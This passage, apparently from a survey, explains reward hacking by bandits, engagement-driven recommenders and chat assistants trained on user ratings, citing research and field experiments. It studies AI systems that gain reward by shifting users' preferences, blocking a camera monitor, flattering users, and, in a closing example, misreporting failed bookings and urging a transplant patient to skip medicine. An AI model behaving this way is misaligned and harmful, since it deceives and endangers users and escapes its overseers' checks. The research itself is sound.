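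Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy algorithm has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck forever if a decoy exists, and that its average loss shrinks to zero if none does. Varied users can also prevent the problem when rewards depend linearly on the users' features, because what the algorithm learns from one user then applies to others. But *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that, without such structure, the algorithm still has a substantial chance of failing even when it starts with many samples of each option.

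UCB avoids this trap when reward rates are fixed, since the bonus for a neglected option keeps growing. But Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration can burden current users for the benefit of future ones and needs extra engineering. Options may also improve while the algorithm isn't choosing them. Zhang (2026) shows in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that an algorithm still has to give up some reward to check for such changes, even when rewards contain little random noise.

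Getting stuck isn't reward hacking in itself, because it also lowers the proxy reward. But it can hide reward hacking by cutting off the data that would reveal it. In the two-item example, UCB leaves thousands of views of B in the log, so an analyst who compared next-day returns could discover the harm. A greedy algorithm might leave only one view of B, which is too few for that comparison.

### New users who resemble satisfied ones

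A bandit's choices can also affect who arrives. Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, study platforms whose new users tend to share the tastes of users they have already satisfied. For example, a news site that runs liberal articles probably attracts more liberal readers. In their model, the platform can't see a new user's tastes. The chance that the next user likes option $a$ is

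$$\frac{(S_a + \theta_a)^\alpha}{\sum_b (S_b + \theta_b)^\alpha},$$

where $S_a$ is the number of rewards the option has earned, $\theta_a$ is its initial popularity and $\alpha$ is the strength of the effect. Users who like the option shown click with probability $\mu_a$, and the others never click.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5 for science articles and 0.3 for politics, and $\alpha$ and both values of $\theta$ are 1. If politics has earned 99 clicks and science none, the next visitor likes science with probability 1/101. Science then gets clicks on about 0.5 percent of views and politics on about 30 percent, although science would get more clicks than politics once it had built up an audience.

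Shah and colleagues prove that UCB has a positive probability of never earning a reward from the best option, so its regret is linear. When a user who doesn't like the best option sees it, UCB lowers its estimate of that option's reward. It then shows the option less often, and people who like the option become less likely to arrive.

More exploration doesn't necessarily solve this. An algorithm that picks options at random for a while and then commits to the one that looks best still has linear regret when $\alpha$ is above 1. In simulations with $\alpha = 1$, it did about as badly as UCB.

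Their own method, Balanced Exploration, keeps showing whichever option has earned the fewest rewards until every option has earned a set number of them. It then commits to the option that needed the fewest views. This keeps the audience mixed while the algorithm learns. When $\alpha = 1$, regret grows only slightly faster than $(\ln T)^2$, which is close to the best possible.

However, Balanced Exploration protects only the measured reward. Regret here compares the platform with one that shows the highest-earning option from the start, until almost every new user prefers it. Shah and colleagues consider it an advantage that a platform can purposefully shift the mix of new users towards a "profit-maximizing population". For a news site meant to serve a broad public, low regret would be evidence that it had narrowed its audience.

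### Suppliers who game the learner

The options, or arms, may belong to people who respond to the algorithm. In Braverman, Mao and colleagues' *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (2017), each arm is an agent, such as a contractor, who receives some value when the learner picks it and decides how much to pass on. For example, one arm might receive 1 each time it is picked and the other 0.8. If they compete, the first can pass on slightly more than 0.8 and win nearly every round, keeping about 0.2. If both pass on nothing, the learner gets nothing and a standard bandit algorithm picks them about equally often, so they gain an average of 0.5 and 0.4 per round, more than either would by competing.

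Braverman and colleagues prove that every algorithm with low regret against arbitrary rewards is vulnerable to this kind of collusion. For each one, there are cases where the arms can settle on strategies that leave the learner with almost no reward per round, and no arm could gain much by changing its strategy alone. The algorithm's regret is still low because no single arm would have yielded much more, given what the arms passed on. The proof shows that this outcome exists, but not that real suppliers would reach it. Braverman and colleagues also design a method, similar to a second-price auction, that gives the learner about as much as the second-best arm is worth. The method fails if the arms' values change over time.

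*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) considers suppliers who choose how enticing to make their headlines. Each supplier picks a click rate $s$ to get as many clicks as possible, while the item's value after a click, $\mu$, stays fixed. In one version, a recommendation is worth $s\mu - \lambda(s-\mu)^2$ to the platform, where the second term is a penalty for headlines that misrepresent the item.

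With $\mu = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 5$, the platform prefers a click rate of 0.88, which is worth 0.672 per recommendation. But if the platform always recommends the supplier with the most valuable item, that supplier has no reason to limit its click rate and chooses 1, which is worth only 0.6. The loss recurs every round even though the platform knows every item's true value.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose that the platform stop recommending suppliers whose click rates differ too much from what their items' value justifies. The platform must then measure value after the click, because an exaggerated headline would register as an improvement if the bandit received only click data. Suppliers can also give the learner false context. In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024), they misreport their items' features to win more recommendations.

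### What low regret guarantees

Many bandit algorithms come with guarantees for changing rewards. Under an adversarial guarantee, the algorithm will do nearly as well as the best single option in hindsight, even if rewards change arbitrarily. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) point out in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that this can be a weak standard, since any single option may be poor much of the time.

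They compare the algorithm with one that always knows the best current option. To make this achievable, they limit the total change in average rewards to a budget $V_T$, adding up the largest change in any option's average at each step. With $K$ options, the lowest regret an algorithm can guarantee is of order

$$(K V_T)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

For two options, a budget of 1 and a million decisions, this is about 12,600, or 1.3 percent of decisions, ignoring constant factors. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, no algorithm can avoid linear regret.

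This guarantee covers click rates that drift because of the news or the season, but it assumes that the changes don't depend on what the algorithm shows. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) examines environments that react to the learner. Like Bowling and Elelimy's measure, standard regret doesn't account for this reaction in evaluating the choices the learner didn't make. In the paper's example, one first choice causes a loss in every later round, whatever the learner does next. A learner that makes this choice has zero standard regret, although a different first choice would have avoided all the losses.

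Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which takes into account how the environment would have reacted to other choices. They prove that no bandit algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment with unlimited memory. If the environment remembers only a fixed number of recent choices, an algorithm can keep policy regret low by repeating each choice for a longer batch of rounds before updating. This might work for users who react to the past week's recommendations, but not for users who leave for good, because that effect is permanent.

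Even low policy regret only limits losses on the measured reward. Suppose A beats B by $\Delta$ per decision on the proxy, while B beats A by $\delta$ on the true objective. An algorithm with proxy regret $R$ after $T$ decisions has picked B about $R/\Delta$ times, so its loss on the true objective is

$$\delta\left(T - \frac{R}{\Delta}\right).$$

If $R$ grows more slowly than $T$, this loss approaches $\delta$ per decision. In such cases, a bandit that is better at raising its proxy does more harm.

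### Comparison with an episodic agent

An agent trained over whole episodes can learn hacks that a bandit can't plan. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking multi-step if the high total reward requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. In one of their simulated tasks, a camera observes an agent moving blocks. The agent should score with one block, but ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to obstruct the camera's view and then score twice. Reinforcement learning credits the first step with the reward that follows, whereas a bandit would credit it only with its immediate reward.

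Looking ahead can also help. In the two-item example, an agent trained to maximise clicks over a user's whole stay would choose B. But it might also gain clicks by encouraging addiction, like Carroll and colleagues' hypothetical recommender.

Problems are also harder to spot in a bandit. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks spread over many steps can be much harder to detect than single-step ones, but in episodic training, engineers can at least replay a whole episode before release. Each of the bandit's decisions looks harmless because it shows a user an item that people like to click. The damage is that some users don't come back, which a monitor that checks only clicks per view won't record.

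## Recommender systems that learn from engagement

A bandit that chooses between a few headlines is a very simple recommender system. The feeds of large social media and video platforms follow the same loop of showing, recording and updating, but they choose from millions of items and learn from many kinds of reaction.

Each time a user opens a feed, software narrows the available posts to a manageable set of candidates. Some come from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts. A model then predicts how the user would react to each candidate. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter's model in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. A typical formula adds up the predictions:

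$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k\, \hat p_k(u,i).$$

Here $\hat p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ will react to item $i$ in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives to that reaction. The feed shows high-scoring items first. The platform logs what it showed and what the user did, and engineers retrain the model on the logs.

Engagement is the proxy reward in this loop. The true objective might be a service that people find worthwhile and keep using. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely receive explicit feedback, such as survey answers or clicks on "do not recommend" buttons, so engagement remains the main target.

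### Three ways to a higher click rate

Engagement can rise because a recommender finds items that suit people better, but also because users' tastes shift, the mix of users changes, or creators adapt what they make. Suppose 600 users each see one item a day. Half are politics fans, who click 20 percent of the time, and half are craft fans, who click 10 percent of the time. Each of the changes below raises the overall click rate from 15 to 16 percent.

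| Change | Users | Clicks per day | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| 60 craft fans become politics fans | 600 | 96 | 16% |
| 100 craft fans leave | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| Creators write more enticing headlines, adding one point to both groups' rates | 600 | 96 | 16% |

The platform can detect that users are leaving from the total number of clicks, which falls while the click rate rises. It could detect a change in taste by following the same people over time. To detect the effect of creators' new headlines, it could show some old items again. If users click on those as seldom as before, the new headlines explain the increase in click rate.

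In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, users' tastes and the mix of users changed together. A feed can also narrow what people see without changing what they like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) calls this a filter bubble, and uses "echo chamber" only for cases where repeated exposure changes a user's interests.

### Simulated users whose tastes can move

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders that plan ahead. They say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it learns a different policy than it would have learned from the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences.

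In one simulation, a Q-learning agent recommended 30 political posts, one after another, to one of five simulated users. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two types. Whenever the agent showed a left-wing or right-wing user a post from the opposing side, the user tended to become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 percent.

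With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the posts finding out their leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. Once these users had moved further left, it showed them mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users and used the same strategy on four users who were not in its training. The centrist user's preferences couldn't move, and the agent mostly showed posts that matched them.

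A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Suppose each opposing post multiplies the user's chance of clicking on their own side's posts by 1.1, an illustrative figure. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average from the strong-left user, while seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18. The seven right-wing posts would get only 0.7 clicks in total, compared with 2.8 for seven left-wing posts, so a learner that counts only the next click would not choose them.

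Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users. They based it on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, and they acknowledge that they simplified it greatly. The experiment therefore shows that a learner will find and use such an effect, but it provides no evidence that real users respond this way.

They also tried a cruder recommender, which picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then kept to the source with the best average so far. It earned about as much reward as the agent. They conclude that the agent learned to tamper even though safer policies earned nearly as much. But about a third of the random posts come from the opposing side, so the cruder recommender also polarises users by accident and gains reward from it.

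In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences if a company deployed it. They trained a neural network on logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. The network learned to estimate each user's current preferences well enough to predict their next choice. The researchers then simulated how the same users would respond to the new recommender, adding each simulated choice to the history used for the next prediction.

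They judge the new recommender's choices by the preferences users have at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The last is meant to approximate how tastes would change without a recommender. The results below come from a test on simulated users, whose true preferences were known. Totals differ slightly from the column sums because of rounding.

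| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its choices would have had no value to users with their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but by less.

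The penalised recommender had somewhat lower engagement but a much higher total. Because it was trained to maximise that total, the result shows that the training worked. Whether the total measures what is good for users remains a matter of judgement.

In this simulation too, the researchers built in an incentive for the recommender to shift users' preferences. The simulated users tended to adopt whatever preferences would be most convenient given what they expected to see. Users whose preferences fell in two regions of the preference space also chose less randomly, which made engagement easier to get from them. Carroll and colleagues say they chose this set-up so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this.

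A real company would have to rely on the learned model of its users. In the experiment, that model estimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's total at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised version was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly understated the harm from the unpenalised one.

### Narrowing while tastes stay fixed

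Retraining can distort a feed even if nobody's tastes change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items arrived and every user picked one item, preferring those they expected to like and those near the top of the list.

The researchers compared two training schedules. In the first, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, then the system trained once on their choices and the simulation ran for another 50. In the second, the system retrained in every round after the first ten, using all the data so far, including choices its own recommendations had influenced.

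To measure how alike people's behaviour became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated

$$J = \frac{\text{number of items both users chose}}{\text{number of items either user chose}}.$$

They compared this overlap with the overlap under ideal recommendations, which match each user's true tastes. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, it rose above that level for all four realistic algorithms and kept rising, but users did not value their choices correspondingly more. Users who got the least value from the system tended to have the most homogenised behaviour.

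This simulation nearly isolates the effect of retraining, but its two schedules also differ in other ways. The system that trained once could recommend only items that existed when it trained, so its recommendations became outdated, which may partly explain why its influence faded. Every simulated user also picked exactly one item per round, so engagement couldn't rise, and the result is not in itself reward hacking.

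A feed can also become more extreme even if none of its users do. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2025) models users who prefer articles near the top of a list and articles that match their own politics. In the model, users with strong views are more likely to like or share what they read. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds $1+\eta$.

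With $\eta = 100$, the value in the paper's strongest setting, a moderate article with 100 clicks and one like scores 200, while a partisan article with 40 clicks and four likes scores 440. The most active users in effect set the proxy for everyone else, because their likes move the partisan article up the list. Moderate users then see it and sometimes click on it because of its position, and those clicks help keep it there.

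### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

None of these simulated feeds includes creators who adapt to it, but creators were central to one of the best-known failures of a real feed. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, but argued that the time would be better spent. The company was replacing one proxy with another that it considered closer to users' well-being.

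*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, The Wall Street Journal, 2021) describes internal documents about the change to Facebook's ranking formula. The new formula gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment. A post that started an argument could therefore do very well, and publishers and political parties noticed. According to one internal report, the social media team of a party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative, and blamed the algorithm.

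Facebook's researchers proposed to stop boosting posts that the model predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for political and health content in 2020. The documents indicate that Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions, so by then the company was using that proxy to decide whether to correct the proxy's faults.

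The case is good evidence that creators respond to a feed's weights, but it can't show how large the effect was. The evidence comes from staff analyses and what political parties said about themselves, with no comparison group. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. People chose the new weights by hand, so the harm didn't depend on a model that keeps learning, although a model retrained on the resulting arguments could have made it worse.

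### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested engagement ranking against users' own judgement. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from the accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

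The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. A standard deviation is the typical variation among tweets in the chronological feed. Readers also felt worse about their opponents after reading the selected tweets.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones shown, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological feed overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform. If the true objective is what users say they want, engagement was a passable proxy for tweets in general but a bad one for political tweets.

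Ranking by stated preference also had a drawback, because it showed users fewer tweets from the other political side. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from the ten tweets each user rated highest, the feeds were less angry and less partisan, mostly because of this reduction. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers chose from only about 20 tweets per user, and a platform with a larger supply might find civil tweets from opponents that users would welcome.

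The study compared two feeds at one moment, so it doesn't show how the algorithm's selection changed as the model learned. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

### Experiments with small effects on opinions

A recommender that chooses angrier content doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and varied how partisan its recommendations were. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, and an earlier version of the paper acknowledges that academic experiments can't detect very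 small effects.

Users' own choices also explain much of what they see. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many commentators had earlier feared that YouTube's recommendations led people to extreme videos. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite similar evidence from Facebook, where users' choices did more than the ranking to limit how much they saw from the opposing political side.

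During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. These users engaged less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that switching an algorithm off may reveal little about its effects. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and hostility between parties didn't change. Switching from the algorithm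 to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on political views.

The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Those who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they later switched back. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. So some of what looks like users' own choice in an audit may result from earlier recommendations.

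Gauthier and colleagues caution that the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in unmeasured ways. The study also cannot establish that engagement ranking caused the political shift. The posts in the algorithmic feed had far more likes, but a platform's owner can also build other preferences into its algorithm.

### Experiments with alternative rankings

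Other researchers have tested rankings of their own design. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants, moving these posts down the feed made people feel warmer towards the other party relative to their own, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

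The longest of these experiments lasted six months. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned each person to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, posts that broke political stereotypes, or news from varied outlets.

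Across all five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on the same scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades. But users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations.

The alternative that added news from across the political spectrum reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans had assumed that exposure to the other side makes people more partisan. News reports may well affect people differently from opponents' posts, but the result is still a reason not to treat the simulated agent's strategy as a forecast.

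The effects on engagement were also mixed. The alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already maximised active time, changing it for other reasons should not have increased that time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which simulated political retweeting, similarly found that a chronological feed would lower engagement on average but raise it in about a third of months. Real feeds may therefore be less optimised for engagement than the simulated recommenders, so further optimisation could improve the service but could also increase reward hacking.

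Researchers who build the engagement ranking themselves don't have to guess what a platform's algorithm does. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment in which 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky received an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one that reduced the influence of politically extreme users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* explains that this last feed gave less weight to accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify, regardless of what their posts said. Both alternatives exposed users to less contentious content than the engagement feed did, while keeping their experience positive.

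### Years of mutual adaptation

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so creators had little reason to change what they made. Stray and colleagues write that their design measures only the direct effect of seeing different content. They expect larger benefits if a whole platform adopted one of their rankings, because creators would adapt and less polarised users would share less polarising posts. By the same reasoning, an experiment that tests a harmful ranking on a few thousand people would miss the harm caused by creators adapting to it. The Facebook documents suggest this harm could be large, but nobody has measured it in a controlled experiment.

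Slow changes are also hard to detect. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the 95 percent confidence interval for the shift in political views extended about 0.08 standard deviations either side of the estimate. A drift of 0.01 standard deviations a month would reach 0.6 over five years, but it would have added less than 0.02 during the seven-week experiment, far too little to detect.

Users may not keep changing at the same pace. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so they suspect that their six-month study captured the full direct effect. But this applies to a ranking rule that stays the same. On a platform that keeps retraining, both the model and the creators can respond to the users' adjustment, which gives users something new to adjust to.

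None of these field experiments separates the effect of continued learning from the effect of ranking by engagement. That would require two feeds with the same engagement formula, one with a frozen model and the other with a model that retrains on data from its own users. Most of the experiments instead compare engagement ranking with some other ranking. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested two rankings that differed in how much they rewarded likes and shares and in whether they were personalised, but both updated live as participants clicked.

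The nearest attempt is Gaffney and colleagues' *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (2026), a registered experiment planned for June to September 2026 on a Bluesky news feed with about 9,000 expected users. It permanently assigns each user to one of nine "worlds". The worlds are split evenly among three ranking rules, and each world's rankings respond to its own users' clicks. If a post does well in one world and badly in another with the same rule, the likely causes are early luck and the feedback that amplifies it.

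Gaffney and colleagues will judge a post's quality by how people react to it in a separate chronological feed, where this feedback has less influence. They expect that rules that spread attention more evenly may also make a post's success less predictable. But posts leave the feed within 48 hours and the three rules stay fixed, so they will measure feedback that lasts days, while a commercial feed and its creators have years to adapt to each other.

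## Chat assistants trained on user ratings

A company can measure approval of a chat assistant's answers directly, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, whereas it has to infer approval of a feed from clicks and viewing time. These ratings cost the company almost nothing and come from the product's users, but they can encourage sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement.

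### How ratings become a reward

In ordinary RLHF, paid annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. A user normally sees and rates only one answer, so developers need methods that work without pairs. One option is to train a classifier that predicts how likely a user is to give an answer a thumbs-up, and then to use its prediction as the reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe such classifiers for the AI characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For a conversation $x$ and answer $y$, let $s$ be 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 if not. Training minimises

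$$-\big[s \log p(x,y) + (1-s)\log(1 - p(x,y))\big],$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the predicted probability. If 30 percent of users approve of a certain kind of answer, the loss is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.3 for it.

Another option is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains the language model directly on individual answers labeled good or bad. Companies can also use less explicit signals. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) lists written comments, the length of users' replies, and classifiers that predict from users' messages whether they are satisfied. Its own method learns from each user's follow-up messages and long-term history.

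Ratings are an uneven sample of what users think. Nie and colleagues found that people often leave clarifying questions unrated and rate the final answer instead, so the classifier trained on these ratings scored long answers above clarifying questions. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common, and the classifier learned to reward those too. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier could predict ratings well by recognising the activity. Nie and colleagues concluded that these classifiers were too easy to exploit to serve as a direct reward, and used them only to help select training examples.

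*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment in which developers trained two versions of a chatbot to attract "love" reactions, one moderately and one aggressively, and randomly assigned users to these or to the existing version. Love reactions rose with the weight given to them in training, and the chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Saying goodbye early would be a way to collect reactions if people tend to react when they say goodbye, as Nie and colleagues observed with thumbs-up.

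Even an honest rating records only what the user thinks at that moment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that people like answers that support their existing views, that harm may appear only after they rate the answer, and that users can't always see what the assistant did. The users who approved of messages Claude had drafted and later regretted sending them are a real example of delayed harm.

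It isn't always clear whether a response that users approve of also benefits them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. Many users found constant praise irritating, but some who were coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation actively sought affirmation. The affirmation may have helped some of them, while other users described becoming dependent on it. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether affirmation helped a user or made them dependent.

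### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let $A = 1$ if an answer agrees with the belief and $A = 0$ if it corrects it, and let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees before optimisation. Training with a KL penalty ideally multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. The probability of agreement then changes by

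$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0.$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over its corrections. Sycophancy increases exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. If optimisation is weak, this means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. If it is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make $m_1 > m_0$ even when corrections have the higher average reward. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs will change little at first.

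Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer gets 0.5 more reward than every correction. With $\beta = 1$, one round of optimisation raises agreement to 29 percent. With $\beta = 4$, it raises agreement to 65 percent. If a product starts each round from the last version and the reward gap stays the same, agreement also reaches 65 percent after four rounds with $\beta = 1$, or after 40 rounds with $\beta = 0.1$. Over those 40 rounds, no single update adds more than 1.3 percentage points.

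The gap in reward between agreeing answers and corrections comes from the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by averaging $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ over all pairs of an agreeing answer and a correction, where $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If this average is positive and the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

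The learned reward can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, suppose the model has one agreeing answer and ten equally common corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60 percent of the time, but prefer it to the tenth only 1 percent of the time. The average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are then about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

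Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. They didn't test this, but every thumbs-up in a chat product comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

The main prediction was tested using public reward models. For each question in which the user was mistaken, a model generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The answers that agreed had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

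However, preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured three families of open models at each stage of training. Sycophancy rose overall from the first stage to the last, but the preference stages added little or nothing to measured opinion sycophancy. The models became much more likely to validate users' feelings and avoid direct advice at an earlier stage, when they learned to imitate example answers. This is good evidence against blaming RLHF for every sycophantic model, but the study didn't test training on live ratings from a product's own users.

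### A penalty for agreeing

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $c$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$c = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

This penalty provably keeps agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the result of training as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. In the example above, the penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty that works on average.

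The paper doesn't report training a model with this correction, though it cites earlier work in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction requires a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, and agreement can be as subtle as a choice of which facts to mention. Optimisation may exploit the detector's errors. The guarantee is also relative to the starting model, so if a company uses each updated model as the new starting point, a model that is already sycophantic becomes the standard for the next one.

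### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues studied what a model learns from user ratings when some users reward harmful answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, in four settings. Another language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In the advice setting, GPT-4o-mini played the users because the smaller, less capable model wasn't realistic enough.

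In each round, the software collected conversations with the current version of the model. It treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated the model with KTO. The conversations started from a pool of about 128,000 situations, so the model could not memorise good replies.

The table gives the average rating before and after training in each setting.

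| Setting | What the model learned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations with users tempted by a harmful habit | To encourage the habit | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Bookings, with a booking tool that always fails | To claim success or steer users away from booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice to users unsure about a risky action | To play down the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

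The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, the trained model told a transplant patient that skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine was unlikely to matter much. In another, it told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small amount of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

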